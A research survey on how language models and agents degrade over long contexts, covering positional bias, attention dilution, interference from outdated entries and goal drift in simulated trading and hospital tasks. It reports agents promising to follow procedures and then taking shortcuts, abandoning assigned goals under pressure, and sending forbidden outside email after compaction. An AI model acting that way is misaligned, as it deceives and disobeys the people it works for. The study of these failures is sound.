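In many heads, the first token receives most of the attention weight although it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head must still put its weight somewhere when it finds no useful information, and the first token is the only one that every later token can attend to. This is probably why the start marker held so much spare weight in the experiments with "Berlin".

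Salvatore and colleagues tested whether attention sinks contribute to primacy by disrupting attention in layers where the first token received, on average, more than 80 percent of a head's weight. Free recall got worse across the whole list, especially for the first word. Running span hardly changed. On the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, while Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning.

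The disruption affected whole layers, so some of the damage may come from heads unrelated to sinks. The intact running span scores are evidence against this, though remembering seven items may be easy enough for a damaged model to do. The effects were smaller in a second task closer to ordinary text prediction, and Llama's performance did not drop when every position mattered equally. The sinks seem to support primacy in these models, but the evidence is weaker for the larger one.

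### Moving the whole question

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers, including four recent releases. They varied the position of the task rather than the position of a fact, placing a GSM8K word problem either in the middle or at the very end of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The rest of the input consisted of word problems with worked solutions, word problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and the news.

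When the task was surrounded by solved problems, moving it from the end of the input to the middle had little or no effect on some models but eliminated nearly all of the accuracy of others. At 64,000 tokens, the small Qwen 2.5 fell from 94 percent to zero and MiMo-v2-Flash from 96 to 8 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98 percent in both positions. Three of the four recent models stayed within 4 points of their score at the end, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

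Unsolved problems were more harmful to the recent models. All four lost 16 to 56 points of accuracy at every length. The table gives results for six of the nine models at 8,000 tokens. The surrounding problems were unsolved for every model except Qwen 2.5, which did worst with solved ones.

| Model | Task at the end (%) | Task in the middle (%) | Task twice in the middle (%) | Task in the middle and at the end (%) |
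|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |

When the task was in the middle, the five older models often solved one of the surrounding problems instead. In that position, 76 percent of their errors matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem. With the task at the end, 22 percent did, and many of those matches were probably coincidences, since the answers are often small whole numbers.

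This may happen because the model misjudges which problem is relevant, not because it has trouble using information in the middle of the input. Someone who receives a long list of unanswered problems has to work out which one to solve, and the last one is a reasonable guess. Zhang and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate the two explanations.

Tests that surrounded the task with ordinary prose support the first explanation. At 8,000 tokens, the prose changed the five older models' scores by at most 4 points. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher with the task in the middle of prose and 88 points lower with it in the middle of solved problems. The exception is Qwen 2.5, which lost about 30 points in long stretches of prose with no rival question, so position explains at least part of its drop.

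Repeating the task at the end is the kind of reminder described in the fourth of the five checks. At 8,000 tokens, it brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal scores. A second copy in the middle helped much less reliably, so the reminder's position matters as well as the repetition. At 64,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues tried the extra copy on four of the older models. Two recovered fully or almost fully, and the other two remained 10 and 12 points below their normal scores.

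The recovery shows that the model could solve the problem, but not that the reminder helped it use the earlier text. The model could have ignored the copy in the middle and solved the one at the end. A better test would be a short reminder that identifies the problem without restating its numbers, such as "answer the question about the bakery". If that restored accuracy, the model could find the text in the middle and had failed only because it hadn't identified what to look for.

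### A filling context window

An agent's context grows with every action, and the U-shaped curve changes as the context gets longer. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that studies with short inputs had found the U shape, while some with very long inputs had not. They therefore measured input length as a share of each model's context window. Their six open models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

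The U-shaped pattern was clearest when the input filled up to half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for information at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for information at the end stayed high. When the window was full, models used a fact more accurately the closer it was to the end. This is a problem for agents because the original request is usually near the start. Longer inputs also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to position.

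The human curve changes with length too. Tan, Ward and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, studied how list length and the order of recall affect what people remember. People tend to begin recalling a short list with its first word and a long list with one of its last few, and where they begin helps determine which words they recall well.

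Veseli and colleagues also asked whether the models failed to find the information or failed to use it. For each problem they wrote two yes-or-no questions. For example, if a text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie, one question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states, and the other is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which has to be inferred.

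Depending on the model, 72 to 82 percent of conclusions were correct when the model got the stated fact right, compared with 35 to 52 percent, no better than guessing, when it got the fact wrong. Position made much less difference once the model had the fact right, and for some models almost none. Most of the position effect therefore arises when the model looks for the information, which sets it apart from goal neglect.

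### Wording and place

A model can also break an instruction that it has plainly read. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied instructions about how to do a job, such as opening each of 50 files individually instead of using one batch command. It compared what models said they would do with the record of what they did. Under the plainest wording ("check these files"), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and then used the shortcut in all ten. None of the six models followed the procedure in any of their 60 sessions. Adding an explicit "do NOT batch read" raised Claude's compliance to 100 percent but left GPT-4o's at zero.

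Shin reports that the content of an instruction explained 35.8 percent of the variation in compliance and its place 8.9 percent. Place means the type of message that carried the instruction: the system's standing instructions, the user's message, the material about tools, or more than one of these. It doesn't mean how deep the instruction sat in a long text, so the result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. The percentages also depend on which wordings and places Shin compared, and a casual request differs a great deal from an outright ban. Place still mattered in one case, as models followed instructions that came with the tools only 26 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent otherwise.

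The broken promises look like goal neglect, but the batch tools also gave the models an attractive shortcut. When Shin removed those tools, compliance rose from zero to about 75 percent. A single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions that tested it. The shortcut can't explain every failure, because models masked private details before analysing a file in only 4 percent of sessions, although they had no batch tool for that task. By contrast, they recorded reasons for their decisions in 97 percent of sessions.

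Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards text people like, such as detailed reasons, without checking whether the model followed the procedure. The pattern fits this explanation, but the experiments didn't vary the reward, so the evidence for it is indirect.

### Similar curves and an open page

Murdock's students saw or heard each word once and could not go back to it, whereas a model's attention heads can access any token in its context at every step. This is why Liu and colleagues found the resemblance surprising. When a model misses a passage, the passage is still in its input but has had too little influence on the answer.

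The two curves also change under different conditions. People show less primacy when the words come quickly, because they have less time to rehearse, but a model's input has no presentation rate. Thirty seconds of counting after the list removes recency in people. In a model, only added text could do something similar, by moving the needed fact away from the end of the context.

A fairer human test would be to give people the same 20 passages on paper, with a time limit, and record whether they find the answer less often when it is in the tenth passage than when it is in the first. Hurried readers might well start at the top and give up before the middle. That would be a failure of search, which is closer to the model's problem than a failure of memory.

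The best argument for a real parallel is that the bias may serve the same purpose in people and models. Salvatore and colleagues cite research showing that human forgetting matches a pattern in the environment, where something that came up recently in the news or in one's email is more likely to come up again. A model that favours recent text may have learned the same pattern from its training data. This argument works well for recency but is weaker for primacy, since T5 learned the same recall task without a primacy bias.

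## Long inputs, clutter and the question of fatigue

After an agent has worked on a bug for six hours, its record is long and holds many similar items, such as several versions of one file or thirty runs of the same test. If the agent now makes more mistakes, the cause could be the record's length, the similar items or the hours of work. Shortening the record helps if length is the problem, removing outdated versions helps if similar items are, and a rest would help only if the agent could tire.

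### Why length alone might matter

The softmax formula gives one reason to expect trouble from length. Suppose a head gives the one relevant token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. Since *e*⁵ is about 148 and *e*⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight in a context of 100 tokens is

148 / (148 + 99) ≈ 60 percent

and in a context of 10,000 tokens it is

148 / (148 + 9,999) ≈ 1.5 percent.

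Each extra token takes only about 0.01 percent of the weight, but together they take nearly all of it. Engineers call this dilution.

A model can learn to avoid this by giving the relevant token a higher score. Among 10,000 tokens, a score of 9.6 would bring that token back to 60 percent of the attention, and each further tenfold increase in length would require another 2.3. Higher scores don't help if similar tokens receive them too. If nine other tokens also score 9.6, the relevant one gets only about 9 percent. A model could therefore handle long inputs well but still be distracted by similar items.

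### Thirty thousand blank spaces

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of input length while making the facts as easy to find as possible. They put all the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. When essays filled the input to about 7,000 tokens, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 59 points from 96 percent. The model could still access the list, since its score fell by only 8 points when the researchers asked it in a separate run to copy out the list and the question exactly.

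Because essays can themselves distract, the researchers next used blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums with 30,000 of them. One of the strange failures came on a problem where x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model wrote that x2 was 100, then a few lines later wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

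In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that no attention head could give it any weight. Accuracy still fell. Dilution can't explain the drop, because exactly the same tokens shared the weight as in the short version.

| Task | Llama, no filler (%) | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens (%) | Mistral, no filler (%) | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
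| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing short programs | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked tokens still count in the numbering of positions, so the only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. Perhaps the models' training included too few texts that required connecting information 30,000 positions apart. Du and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

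Distance can't be the whole cause either. When the researchers put the spaces before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Dilution is again a possible cause here, so dilution and distance may each account for part of the loss.

Larger commercial models held up much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the numbers perfectly at every length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and Gemini gained 6. The results for Claude are hard to trust because Du and colleagues report identical figures for two unrelated tasks, and a loss of 67.6 points on exam questions where the other two models lost 1 and 4. Their results therefore support the claim in their title well for small open models but rather weakly for the commercial ones.

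The proposed remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant facts, then answer in a new context that contains only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o had less room to improve, and gained 2 to 4 points on the harder of two tests with sets of documents. The method depends on copying the right facts, which is easy when they are all at the start of the input.

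### Context rot in mid-2025

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) shows how far the leading models of July 2025 shared the problem. Chroma develops retrieval software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of long contexts, but its experiments are careful. It did nearly 200,000 runs across 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and kept each task the same while the input grew.

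In one test, the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer (to write every week) was buried in a long collection of essays. Models did well on short inputs even when the question and the answer shared little wording. Their accuracy fell as inputs got longer, and it fell faster when the wording was less similar. Adding a sentence that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question, such as one about the best tip from a college professor, lowered accuracy further. Adding four lowered it more, and these drops were larger on longer inputs.

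Chroma also moved the answer to 11 positions and found no notable effect, so the weakness in the middle of the input does not appear in every task. When they made mistakes, Claude models more often replied that the text contained no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

### Old entries and new ones

Someone who parks in a different space each morning may walk to yesterday's space in the evening. Psychologists call this proactive interference, which means that older information makes it harder to recall newer information of the same kind. In the standard experiment, people learn to pair a cue with one word, then with another, and have to recall the latest one. Earlier pairs lower their accuracy, but Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) suggest that the effect soon levels off, perhaps because people drop an outdated pair when they learn a new one.

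Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a version for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 categories and then has to give the latest entry for each one. For example, "visual art: Basquiat" might replace "visual art: Pollock". Each category gets between 3 and 400 updates, and the categories are mixed in random order.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. Medium-sized models started out perfect and, with one exception, scored zero at 400 updates, while the largest models still did fairly well. Across 30 open models, parameter count predicted resistance to interference, but context window size did not.

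Most wrong answers were outdated entries. With few updates, models usually gave an entry from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong entry came from much further back, and under the heaviest load, models often gave entries that had never appeared in the stream.

More updates also make the input longer, so this result can't separate the effect of clutter from that of length. As a control, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream constant and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and below 5 percent with all 46, so length alone was not enough to make it fail. But the control is weaker evidence about old entries than Wang and Sun suggest, because each category had the same number of them in both conditions and only the number of answers grew. A cleaner test would fix both the length and the number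 of questions, and replace some of the old entries with unrelated text.

Wang and Sun argue that a single limited resource, similar to human working memory, explains all their results. Part of their evidence is that longer entries are harder, with every model scoring below 40 percent on entries of ten words. But errors on individual words could also produce such scores without any shared resource running out. A model that got each word right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only 35 percent of the time.

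Telling people to forget outdated material helps them somewhat. Wang and Sun tried this as a fix for models, inserting a line that told the model to forget all earlier updates to a category. Accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers clustered around the entries just before that line. Models could also correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream, but this did not improve their accuracy. In three of four comparisons, models that reason in writing did as badly as their ordinary versions or worse.

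Wang and Sun found that it worked better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current entries, the assistant gives them, and the user starts a new task. With this exchange in the stream, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Perhaps the model learned in training that a finished exchange matters less than the one in progress, whereas few training texts contain an instruction to forget.

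The models had the needed entry in their context and understood the task, so neither missing information nor a misread rule explains the error. The old and new entries match the question equally well and differ only in their order, much like the nine rival tokens in the calculation above. The closest human counterpart is an error of memory, such as walking to yesterday's parking space, which a person can do while concentrating fully. Psychologists would not normally call this a lapse of attention.

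### Eight identical requests

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and models have since improved greatly on a related test called multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a very long conversation in which the user repeatedly asks for the same thing, such as a poem about rain, and gets a different reply each time. The model then has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third. The eight-needle version contains eight identical requests.

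In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 97.3 percent on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 86.0 percent at 64,000 to 128,000, and 36.6 percent at 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and *GPT-6 Astra* show how quickly scores on the longest conversations rose.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (%) | 512,000 to 1 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
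| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, on the day the model was released, that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems with long contexts. That seems right for a handful of similar requests. But MRCR involves only eight such requests and requires one answer, while Wang and Sun's stream has 400 outdated entries and requires 46 answers. MRCR results therefore don't show how GPT-6 Astra, or its successor in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, would do on that stream.

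The percentages also need care. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* explains that the official score measures how closely the model's text matches the right reply, so 96.3 percent is an average similarity, not the share of correct answers. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results, lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at about 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9 to 77.0 percent. The scores differ in who ran the test and how they averaged the results.

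The same survey reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0 percent at a million tokens in Anthropic's own tests, so GPT-5.4's 36.6 percent was not the best that a model of early 2026 could do. However, OpenAI lists the newer Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2 percent. Either Claude got much worse at this task, or the two companies tested it differently.

### Following arrows through a long list

GraphWalks takes more work than MRCR, in which a model has to find one passage. The model reads a long list of arrows between randomly named points, follows the arrows outward from one point for a given number of steps, and lists the points it reaches. Each step depends on the one before, so no single passage contains the answer.

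GraphWalks scores still fell steeply on longer lists in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0 percent on lists of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4 percent on lists of 256,000 to a million. GPT-5.5 scored 73.7 percent at 256,000 tokens and 45.4 percent at a million. On the easier task of finding only the points with an arrow to a given point, its score still fell from 90.1 to 58.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 percent on the full search at a million tokens. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has no row for GraphWalks, so the decline may have shrunk since then, as it did on MRCR.

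Even a steep decline in GraphWalks scores on longer inputs is poor evidence that length itself causes the errors. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks list describes a bigger graph, which is harder to search. A person searching it by hand would also make more mistakes.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* comes closer to separating the two. It describes an experiment on lists of up to about 200,000 tokens that removed only arrows the search could never reach, until a quarter of the input remained. GPT-5.5's score went from 0.66 to 0.70, Claude Opus 4.7's went from 0.70 to 0.66, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. None of these changes was statistically reliable, though with only 50 graphs the experiment could have missed a modest effect. At these lengths, then, the irrelevant arrows did little harm, and the models lost most of their points on the relevant part of the graph.

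When the experimenters instead cut the middle of the list without regard to relevance, which often removed arrows the search needed, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.27. Shortening the context helps only if it removes the right text. This is easy for an experimenter who has the answer but much harder for software shortening an agent's record in the middle of a job.

### Can a model tire?

None of these effects depends on how long a model has been working. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, argue that something like fatigue does build up as a model writes. They combine three signals, which they compute afresh for each new token:

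- **Attention to the prompt:** the average weight that the heads in the last layer give to the original prompt.
- **Drift:** the distance between the current token's vector and the vector of the prompt's last token.
- **Entropy:** a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next one.

They convert each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The attention penalty *A* rises as the prompt loses weight, the drift penalty *D* rises with distance, and the entropy penalty *E* rises when entropy leaves a fixed "healthy" band in either direction. The Fatigue Index is

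0.40 *A* + 0.35 *E* + 0.25 *D*

The main experiments used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, which produced 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens. The index correlated strongly with the share of repeated text, at between 0.82 and 0.86 on three sets of questions, although Marwah and colleagues give 0.94 in their summary. The correlation was only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens, so the index gives little early warning of repetition.

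Marwah and colleagues also tested how well each signal identifies the most repetitive quarter of the texts. Their measure is the chance that a text from that quarter gets a higher value than a text from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. The full index scored 0.976 and entropy alone scored 0.954. Entropy's strong result is not surprising, because a model that is repeating itself usually gives one next word a very high probability. The index therefore detects repetition partly by measuring one of its symptoms, a problem that Marwah and colleagues acknowledge.

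Loss of attention to the prompt is the signal that sounds most like losing focus, but it scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. The most repetitive texts tended to come with more attention to the prompt. Marwah and colleagues still give this signal the largest weight because, they argue, it reflects how well a model follows instructions, but their tests of the index measured repetition, not instruction-following.

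The timing doesn't look like fatigue either, because fatigue builds up over the course of a task. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then slowly approached a ceiling of about 0.94. With a prompt of 1,446 tokens instead of 192, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start.

The index can also give false alarms. When a model is almost certain that "Berlin" comes next, and is correct, its entropy is near zero, which adds nearly 0.35 to its index. Llama-2-13B-Chat had low entropy because it kept producing stock refusals. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue", though they state that the word fatigue is an analogy. Their index detects repetitive text in small models, which could be useful, but the name overstates what it measures.

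The vigilance decrement shows how loose the analogy is. A break can restore a tired observer without erasing what they know, but it does nothing for a language model, whose weights do not change while it works. A fresh context does help the model because it removes the accumulated input, as it did when Mistral answered from the facts it had copied out.

To find out why an agent declines over six hours, researchers could stop it at the six-hour mark and let it continue from several versions of its context: the original, one without outdated files and test results, one without the agent's earlier mistakes (since errors can lead to more errors), and one with everything irrelevant replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the agent recovered only with the neutral text, for example, the cause would be the content of the irrelevant material rather than its length.

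Starting afresh can lose information, as when Yue's agent lost an instruction during compaction. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, whereas older models relied on repeated compaction. This keeps the working context short without destroying the record. But the agent will find a forgotten rule in an old window only if something in its notes or current task leads it to search for such a rule.

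## Drift from the assigned goal over a long episode

Goal drift is an agent's growing departure from the objective it received at the start. An agent can stray because its instructions have dropped out of the context, but it can also stray while they are still there. Both cases look the same to a user who returns hours later to find the agent doing something nobody asked for. The best-known experiments on goal drift keep the instructions in the context throughout, so missing information can't explain the drift they find.

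### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated stock market, where a language model manages a portfolio for a fictional fund. Its standing instructions (the system prompt) give it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, the agent gets a budget, reads the news and trades. The stocks fall into two groups, so a purchase that serves one goal works against the other.

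The agent also receives messages that favour the other goal without directly ordering it to change its own. If its job is to cut emissions, a pension fund trustee may complain about poor returns, or a news story may praise a more profitable rival. Once the agent starts to drift, it receives articles praising the new strategy.

To score a run, Arike and colleagues calculate the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal. They subtract this from the share in a baseline run without pressure, and count a negative result as zero:

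drift = (aligned share at baseline) − (aligned share under test)

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget in the right stocks at baseline and 60 percent under pressure gets a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Money it leaves unspent also counts as drift.

The team tested four models from 2024 with two system prompts. With the weak prompt, which only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most under the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The strong prompt also called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to completely ignore the other one, which nearly eliminated the drift.

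Both prompts were at the start of the context, equally far from the agent's later decisions. If the models had drifted because they could no longer use an instruction that far back, a few extra sentences in the same place should not have helped so much.

The strong prompt did not prevent drift in a harder version called goal switching. The agent's real goal is to cut emissions, but it must first maximise profits until the fund manages 5 billion dollars. It has to check the total itself, notice when the fund reaches the target, switch to cutting emissions, and sell the high-emission stocks it has accumulated. Arike and colleagues count a failure to sell these stocks as drift through inaction, which they score separately.

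Three of the four models drifted substantially in this version, GPT-4o mini after only 16 steps. They drifted more after a longer profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

### Distance or imitation

A long profit phase both moves the agent's decisions further from the instruction and fills the context with examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects.

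To test whether distance from the instruction caused the drift, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure and grew only slightly with length. Distance therefore explains little of the drift in this simulation, although blank filler was enough to make small models worse at arithmetic.

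To test for imitation, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with nonsense. An agent that copied these replies would never use its trading tools and would get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original simulation also tended to drift most in this test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the result only suggestive.

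The nonsense test is also rather indirect. It shows that models can copy the form of their earlier replies, which is a problem for individual steps as well as goals. But an agent that keeps buying oil stocks may be doing something more sensible, such as treating its past actions as evidence of what its job is.

In a third test, the models swapped records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Claude bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record. Most of the individual differences were again too small to be statistically reliable, and a large gap between the two models remained.

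Results from another simulation also suggest that drift does not simply increase with length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

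### Taking over a drifting record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used the record-swapping test as its main experiment. The team ran the stock simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a profit goal and 30 steps of pressure, they all showed practically no drift. Only the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

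The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and let the newer models continue it for another ten. They used a score based on the current portfolio, so that an agent could return to zero by correcting its course:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

*A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget. A portfolio split 80 to 20 in favour of the stocks that fit the goal scores 0.2, and an even split scores 0.5. This score has no baseline to subtract, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

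Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini, which had shown no drift of their own, adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and generally increased it after taking over. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every model continued from the same record, so it is hard to say how often other records of drift would have this effect.

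Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own record would influence it more strongly. In their goal reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt at the top of the context to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. From then on, the agent received messages urging it to pursue profit. Qwen3 and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did Claude in most runs when it could reason in writing. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

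A new employee who inherits a project might make the same mistake as Qwen3. If the job description lists one goal but the files contain years of uninterrupted work on another, the employee could reasonably conclude that the description is out of date. Nobody has tested how people would respond to these trading records.

### Naming the goal without following it

The inherited drift resembles goal neglect more closely when the agent states its goal correctly and then acts against it. This happened often in goal switching. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps cutting emissions, then ten more in which it should have pursued profit, before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal, but only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps.

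The others mainly failed to sell. They spent each new budget on profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks from the earlier phase. In a run without a change of model, Qwen3 wrote that profit was its "sole objective" and named two old holdings as "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell, although the system prompt included an instruction to move money out of investments that no longer served the goal.

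In Duncan's experiments, too, people could state a rule that they had failed to follow. But they had hardly applied the rule at all, while the trading agents applied theirs only to new money. Writing down the goal moments before acting didn't help Qwen3, so the instruction's distance from the decision is an unlikely cause. Qwen3's stated reason suggests that it was too cautious about what it was allowed to do.

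An unclear prompt can produce the same behaviour. Menon and colleagues repeated the first takeover experiment without the sentence saying that the budget included existing investments. GPT-5-mini, which recovered reliably with the full prompt, now kept some of the wrong stocks. Most other models did about equally well with both prompts or slightly better with the full one. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the drift in GPT-5-mini but not in the other models.

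The older models fit the description of goal neglect less well. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named a wrong goal. GPT-4o mini, whose purchases drifted most, gave a wrong or mixed answer in a large majority of runs, even though the correct goal was still in its context.

### A lapse or a decision

Some of this drift may not be a failure of attention. Arike and colleagues found that the pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to what developers train models to value, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. An email saying that higher returns would help pensioners caused more drift than a blunt demand for profit. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o mini acted against the goal even though it had registered both the goal and the facts. It correctly identified the oil company Chevron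 as the stock with the highest expected growth, then bought the wind-turbine maker Vestas, citing environmental criticism of the fund.

A second simulation by Menon and colleagues shows the problem with the word "drift" even more clearly. The agent manages an emergency room queue and is instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Critically ill patients have a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. The drift score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes, so an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front counts as drifting, though a human manager who did the same would probably call it a matter of conscience. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule under pressure, and nearly all returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

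Developers generally train models to rank the system prompt above a user's messages, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a profit goal in the system prompt, immediately followed by a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude usually followed the user, and in one run Claude wrote that its goal "has been changed".

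This test predicted drift poorly. Qwen3 scored just below the two GPT models, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. The Gemini models did badly on the test but switched goals without difficulty when the system prompt changed. Deciding which of two explicit instructions takes priority seems to be a different skill from resisting a misleading record.

In ordinary work, a later request often replaces an earlier one, and it can be hard to tell a change to a task from a new task. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that its earlier models sometimes wrongly treated a user's corrections as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra handles this better, but published no score for it.

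Drift is better explained as a decision when the agent's reasoning cites the competing request and a clearer instruction changes its behaviour. This explanation fits most of the drift under pressure, which the strong prompt nearly eliminated. It fits goal switching less well, because the system prompt specifies when to switch and forbids mixing the two goals. An agent that still continues with the old phase has either missed the switch or been influenced too much by the record of its earlier actions.

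### When the instruction is gone

All these agents could still read their instructions. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) uses the term "commitment drift" for cases where the goal is missing from later contexts. When Arjmandi removed the part of a game-playing agent that stored its plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from zero to 100 percent. This is expected, since the agent could no longer see the plan. The agent also never completed a level of any game, with or without the stored plan. The distinction is useful, but compaction provides better evidence for it.

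Agents sometimes replace their record with a summary or a selection before the context window is full, because long inputs lower performance (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). This replacement, called compaction, can do harm if it is badly timed. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research agent whose software made summaries at fixed intervals. One summary came in the middle of a chain of reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified.

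*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when a summary omits a rule. In one task, an agent learns that it must never send email outside the company, works through a series of harmless requests, and is then asked to email an outside lawyer. Across nine such tasks, seven models never broke the rule while it was in their context. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never received the rule, they took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time.

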